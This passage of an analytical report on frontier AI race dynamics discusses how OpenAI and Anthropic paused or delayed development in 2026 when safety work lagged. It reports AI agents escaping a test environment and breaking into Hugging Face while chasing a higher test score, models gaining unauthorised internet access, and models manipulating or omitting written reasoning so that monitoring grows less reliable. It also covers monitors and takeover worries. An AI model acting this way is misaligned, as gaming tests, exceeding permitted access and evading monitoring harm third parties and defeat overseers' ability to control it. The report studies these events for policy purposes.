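Choosing what to work on is one such task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A model guessing at random would match or beat the best model's score about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, they scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

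Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of good judgement, since the experts may be wrong. A model might also do useful research if people chose its projects. But their speed would then limit the research, and the share of work that AI can't speed up would be far from zero. There is no sign yet that this share shrinks as models improve at other tasks.

AI's uneven abilities also affect when a leader should use its lead. According to the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, AI may be much worse at conceptual research that is hard to check than at making systems more capable. By the time AI could take over safety work, it might already have sped up capability research enormously. The leader would then have to pause and hold off its rivals when each month of delay would sacrifice the most progress.

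### Whether racing keeps safety research immature

So far, this report has treated safety research as something a developer brings to a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing also makes safety research less effective and slows its progress.

A racing developer gets less safety from the same knowledge than one that can stop. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, and the results are nearly useless to a developer that will continue regardless. Methods for controlling untrustworthy AI work only up to some level of capability, so they protect a developer only if it can stay below that level.

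Racing leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it, so they will have learned less about safety by the time any given level of capability arrives. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety.

Those who favour racing reply that researchers need frontier systems to make progress. Findings about weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and the strongest systems are also the most useful for doing the research. *The Checklist*, an outline of the safety work that Anthropic would need to do, similarly argues that a developer loses much of its ability to do safety research if it falls behind in computing power or misses an important new method. Going slowly gains little if it slows safety research as well.

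The two arguments differ over how much researchers learn from seeing a new system and how much from spending time with it. Suppose researchers gain 3 units of safety knowledge as soon as a new generation of systems exists, and 1 more for every month they study it. They learn 9 units from a generation that lasts six months, the normal pace, and 6 if racing cuts that to three months. After a year they have learned 24 units by racing, compared with 18 at the normal pace, but they have also gone through four generations instead of two and know a third less about each. Danger depends on how capable the systems are, so knowledge per generation matters more than knowledge per year.

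In this calculation, racing does no harm only if researchers learn everything they can from a new system as soon as they have it. Their need for frontier systems is a better argument against dropping out of the race than against using up a lead by pausing. A leader that pauses still has the most capable system and can study it for as long as the lead lasts, while a developer that has fallen far behind may have to ask a rival for access. Neither side has measured how much safety research depends on new systems and how much on time, and the answer probably varies between methods.

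Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that preventing misuse requires politics as well as technical knowledge, as does reaching an agreement that removes a country's reason to attack a rival that is about to win. AI may help people deliberate, but legislatures and negotiators can't work a hundred times as fast. A seven-month lead might be long enough to finish an important piece of safety research but too short to pass a law requiring rivals to use it.

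## What AI companies have done when safety work lagged

A lead gives a developer time for safety work only if the developer is willing to slow down. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that safety work was falling behind, and each paused part of its own development for some weeks. The pauses are better evidence of this willingness than the statements, because a company loses little by calling on everyone to slow down.

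### What the companies had promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written safety framework describing the safeguards a dangerous model needs before the company develops it further or deploys it. Each framework also accounts for the possibility that a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards.

| Framework | Version | What the company would do about such a rival |
|---|---|---|
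| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | October 2024 | Perhaps lower its safeguards, while acknowledging the danger and urging the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | February 2026 | Delay its own development if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
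| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | No provision for rivals |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Perhaps lower its safeguards, if it says so publicly, overall risk does not rise much and it stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | February 2025 | Perhaps not adopt its own protocols unless other developers adopt similar ones |

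Anthropic has changed its wording the most. The 2026 version of its safety policy no longer promises to stop, regardless of what other developers do, whenever its safeguards are not ready. Anthropic now promises to delay when it is ahead, which is when delaying does a careful developer the least harm. But a company near the front may not know whether it is ahead, because it can't see its rivals' unreleased models.

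OpenAI's conditions prevent it from matching a careless rival's safeguards, but they could still allow it to weaken its own substantially. If a rival's safeguards stopped half of all attacks and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could lower its own to 51% and remain the more protective of the two. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this.

These provisions matter less when safeguards take little computing power or time. Anthropic would gain almost nothing by dropping classifiers that use less than 1% of its computing power, even if every rival dropped theirs. A company is more likely to invoke such a provision to avoid a safeguard that takes months.

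OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), its models were approaching or reaching danger levels that the company had only imagined when it wrote most of the document. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The risk assessments in that framework apply to released models, and to internal use only for some risks. This leaves a gap, because the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before release.

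### A statement from employees

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. Its condition was that several well-funded developers near the frontier, in more than one country, stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026).

The following month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind.

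The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

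The statement attributes this reluctance to "intense competitive pressure", which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared to a prisoner's dilemma. The statement shows that many people inside rival companies see the race much as the models describe it. It is not evidence that any of their employers would accept a loss, because the companies gave up nothing when their employees signed.

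### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI stopped work first. After the break-in, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided case by case what could resume. On August 7 it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have "Critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls.

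OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence that its models were aligned.

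OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Its new monitors look for break-ins and data theft by its own models during training and testing, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this system adds about 20% to the computing power of the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of computing power, about 83% would be left for the work itself. This safety tax is much higher than the 0.8% for Anthropic's classifiers, although the two systems do different jobs.

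Much of the August delay came from ordinary computer security. OpenAI had to separate its test environments more strictly from the internet and from each other, remove vulnerable shared services and limit access rights. Engineers already knew how to do these things, so OpenAI could have saved time by doing them earlier, but better safety research would not have helped much. The largest training run is a better example of immature research causing delay, because OpenAI was waiting for evidence about how its models would behave.

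The pause left much of OpenAI's research running. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The hold on the largest run may even have increased the number of small experiments. On September 1, only 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards it planned for the release.

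Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might now release models on different schedules.

Anthropic's position fits the claim that a developer with mature safety methods can meet its standard without losing time. But its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. Three months later, Anthropic decided its alignment and security were not good enough for its next generation of models.

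Pausing may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. For a company that depends on a small number of researchers, keeping them could make up for some of the lost time.

### Pachocki's warning and the September pause

Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* on September 6 that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common, and said OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary.

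According to Pachocki's essay, OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, but its tests show that this safety method is becoming less reliable as AI improves. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down. Pachocki expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. In terms of the pacing models, capability is rising while one of the methods that determine the safety threshold is weakening.

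Pachocki nevertheless wants OpenAI to keep working on AI that improves itself, because he considers it the only way to stay at the frontier. He argues that defenders need powerful AI to counter the dangers from other systems, and that past advances in alignment came from general AI research. On the day he called for caution, OpenAI also reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026).

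Two weeks later OpenAI paused work again. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August it had announced controls meant to prevent this, so either they had failed or they did not yet cover every system. A company can install safeguards within weeks without knowing whether they work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and OpenAI can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI keeps to that standard, a lack of convincing safety evidence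 could delay its training even when nothing has gone wrong.

OpenAI later said that this pause had hurt it competitively, and that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. At the end of November it proposed common thresholds that no developer could cross without first showing that its safeguards were adequate. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass.

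OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. This could help with a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms cannot sustain pacing if they learn too late that a rival has sped up. But a company that published these scores only for released models could still race in secret.

### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's delay

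In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps and committed Anthropic to taking only one of them alone. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether the company kept its promises. The other two steps were common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development among companies in democratic countries, and then an agreement with authoritarian governments.

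Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the internet.

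Amodei later wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI and chip companies agreed to that same month, called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Because the Accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, a company can comply without giving up its lead. Common rules also put each signatory at less of a disadvantage than acting alone would, since its rivals face the same burden.

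#### A six-week delay

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

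Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and stopped completely, six weeks would use up half of it. But Anthropic has stopped only pretraining, which the AI Futures Project estimated would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that estimate is right, Anthropic gives up about 3% of such a lead, and the world gains only those two or three days. Even a full six-week delay would be only 6–12% of the one or two extra years that Amodei wants.

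Anthropic will also wait 14 days, on a trial basis, before using a frontier-advancing model to research more capable ones. Amodei wants an industry-wide minimum wait about four to six times as long.

Outsiders couldn't easily tell how much progress Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. A third, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, and that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn. Anthropic may therefore have lost less ground than it would have from the same delay a year earlier.

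#### Why Anthropic does not stop alone

RogerDearnaley also offered a hypothetical calculation that could explain Anthropic's wider strategy. In it, AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then be a mistake if it let the rival win the race.

A limited delay could still be worthwhile. Suppose Anthropic would certainly win without a delay, and a delay would raise its chance of success from 80% to 95% if it still won. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of being overtaken is below about 43%. If the rival were as safe as Anthropic, with an 80% chance of success, any delay that left Anthropic some chance of winning would be worthwhile. The case for hurrying therefore depends on Anthropic's belief that its rivals are less careful, and they may believe the same about Anthropic.

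### Models that companies have not released

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published on November 24, Axios reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

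A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but this may not slow the race, because the company can still use the model to speed up its own research and rivals can't see how far ahead it is. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models internal, which would protect the public from misuse but not from a model that escaped.

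If the report is right, both companies are holding back more than their public releases suggest, which leaves more room for risk compensation.

### The "race to the top"

By a "race to the top," Amodei means that Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers then leads other companies to adopt them. His case for staying near the front therefore does not depend on Anthropic finishing first. In his second essay, he rejects the interpretation that Anthropic should build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

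He gives recruitment as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks a leading company has more of this influence, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

If he is right about recruitment, a developer can recover part of what it spends on safety work, even when that work doesn't improve its product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, generally likes the method but warns that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits.

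The use of outside evaluators is the clearest case in which a rival followed. Anthropic committed in September to embedding them and started in October with staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, but so may the Accord and OpenAI's need to restore trust after the break-in. OpenAI acted first on pausing and Anthropic followed three months later, so a company can set an example without having a reputation for caution.

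Amodei also claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes does not, and that in other cases circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious.

Government action makes such claims harder to check, because a company's release dates alone would not show which delays it had chosen. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

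Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic's success draws others into a race towards superintelligent AI as well as a race to be responsible. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the second race makes up for the first. Since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place, the case for staying in front depends on how much stronger a company's influence is when it leads.

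### Who gains from a slowdown

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think Anthropic's call in June was genuine. He told Scientific American that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably sincere but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf says that Anthropic is winning the race and that all of Amodei's proposals benefit it, partly because they would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way.

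A shared slowdown gives the leader more time to profit from its lead. If every company moves at half speed, a lead that a rival could have closed in six months lasts twelve. But a leader that slows down alone gives up part of its lead, so self-interest explains Amodei's conditional proposals better than it explains Anthropic's six-week delay.

Followers can gain from a slowdown too, especially if the leader has to slow down more. OpenAI, which Karpf described as losing to Anthropic, also says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that pacing requires collective action and government incentives. A proposal that helps its author may still be a good one, since in the models, mutual restraint works only if firms expect to gain from it.

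Karpf's objection to self-regulation is harder to answer. He argues that banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the law requires it, and that supervision fails without the threat of legal enforcement. Evaluators who earn much less than the staff around them will be tempted to apply for jobs at the company they are checking. If AI companies or their investors pay evaluators as well as those staff, the evaluators are not independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud led to its collapse.

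OpenAI's arrangements with its assessors include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may help with the first problem, but they do not give assessors the power to stop a training run. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei now wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants the law to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Until such a law exists, each company decides for itself when its safety work has caught up.

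### Whether the companies lost ground

The table compares the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic began themselves.

| Pause | What stopped | What the other company did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models for release, and its largest planned run | Anthropic said it didn't need to pause |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Anthropic delayed pretraining in November, but gave other reasons |
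| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | OpenAI had proposed common rules the day before Anthropic announced the delay |

OpenAI does not seem to have fallen behind. Its GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. They may have been reacting to other news, though, and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks.

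These results don't rule out that pausing sets a developer back. A loss of a few weeks would be almost impossible to see in public tests, where OpenAI's position relative to the general trend moved by nearly eight months in the autumn of 2024 alone. The strongest internal models may also rank differently from the public ones. Computing power probably matters more than a short pause, and Pachocki observes that even progress in algorithms tends to go to those with the most computing power.

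The timing of pauses also makes them look less damaging to the company than they are. OpenAI paused in August partly because Astra was so capable, and a company with a powerful new model is likely to do well over the following months whether or not it pauses. A fair comparison would require a similar company that had a similar model and didn't pause, but none exists.

These cases could mislead readers about who is cautious. In August OpenAI paused while Anthropic, which has the stronger reputation for caution, continued. By November Anthropic was delaying its next model. Both companies say they put safety first, but their pauses lasted weeks, and neither has yet permanently given up the lead to meet its own standard.

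METR found in the autumn that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If METR's embedded staff repeated that measurement in January, they could show how much the delay had slowed Anthropic. A similar measurement at OpenAI would show whether Anthropic's closest rival had used the time to catch up.
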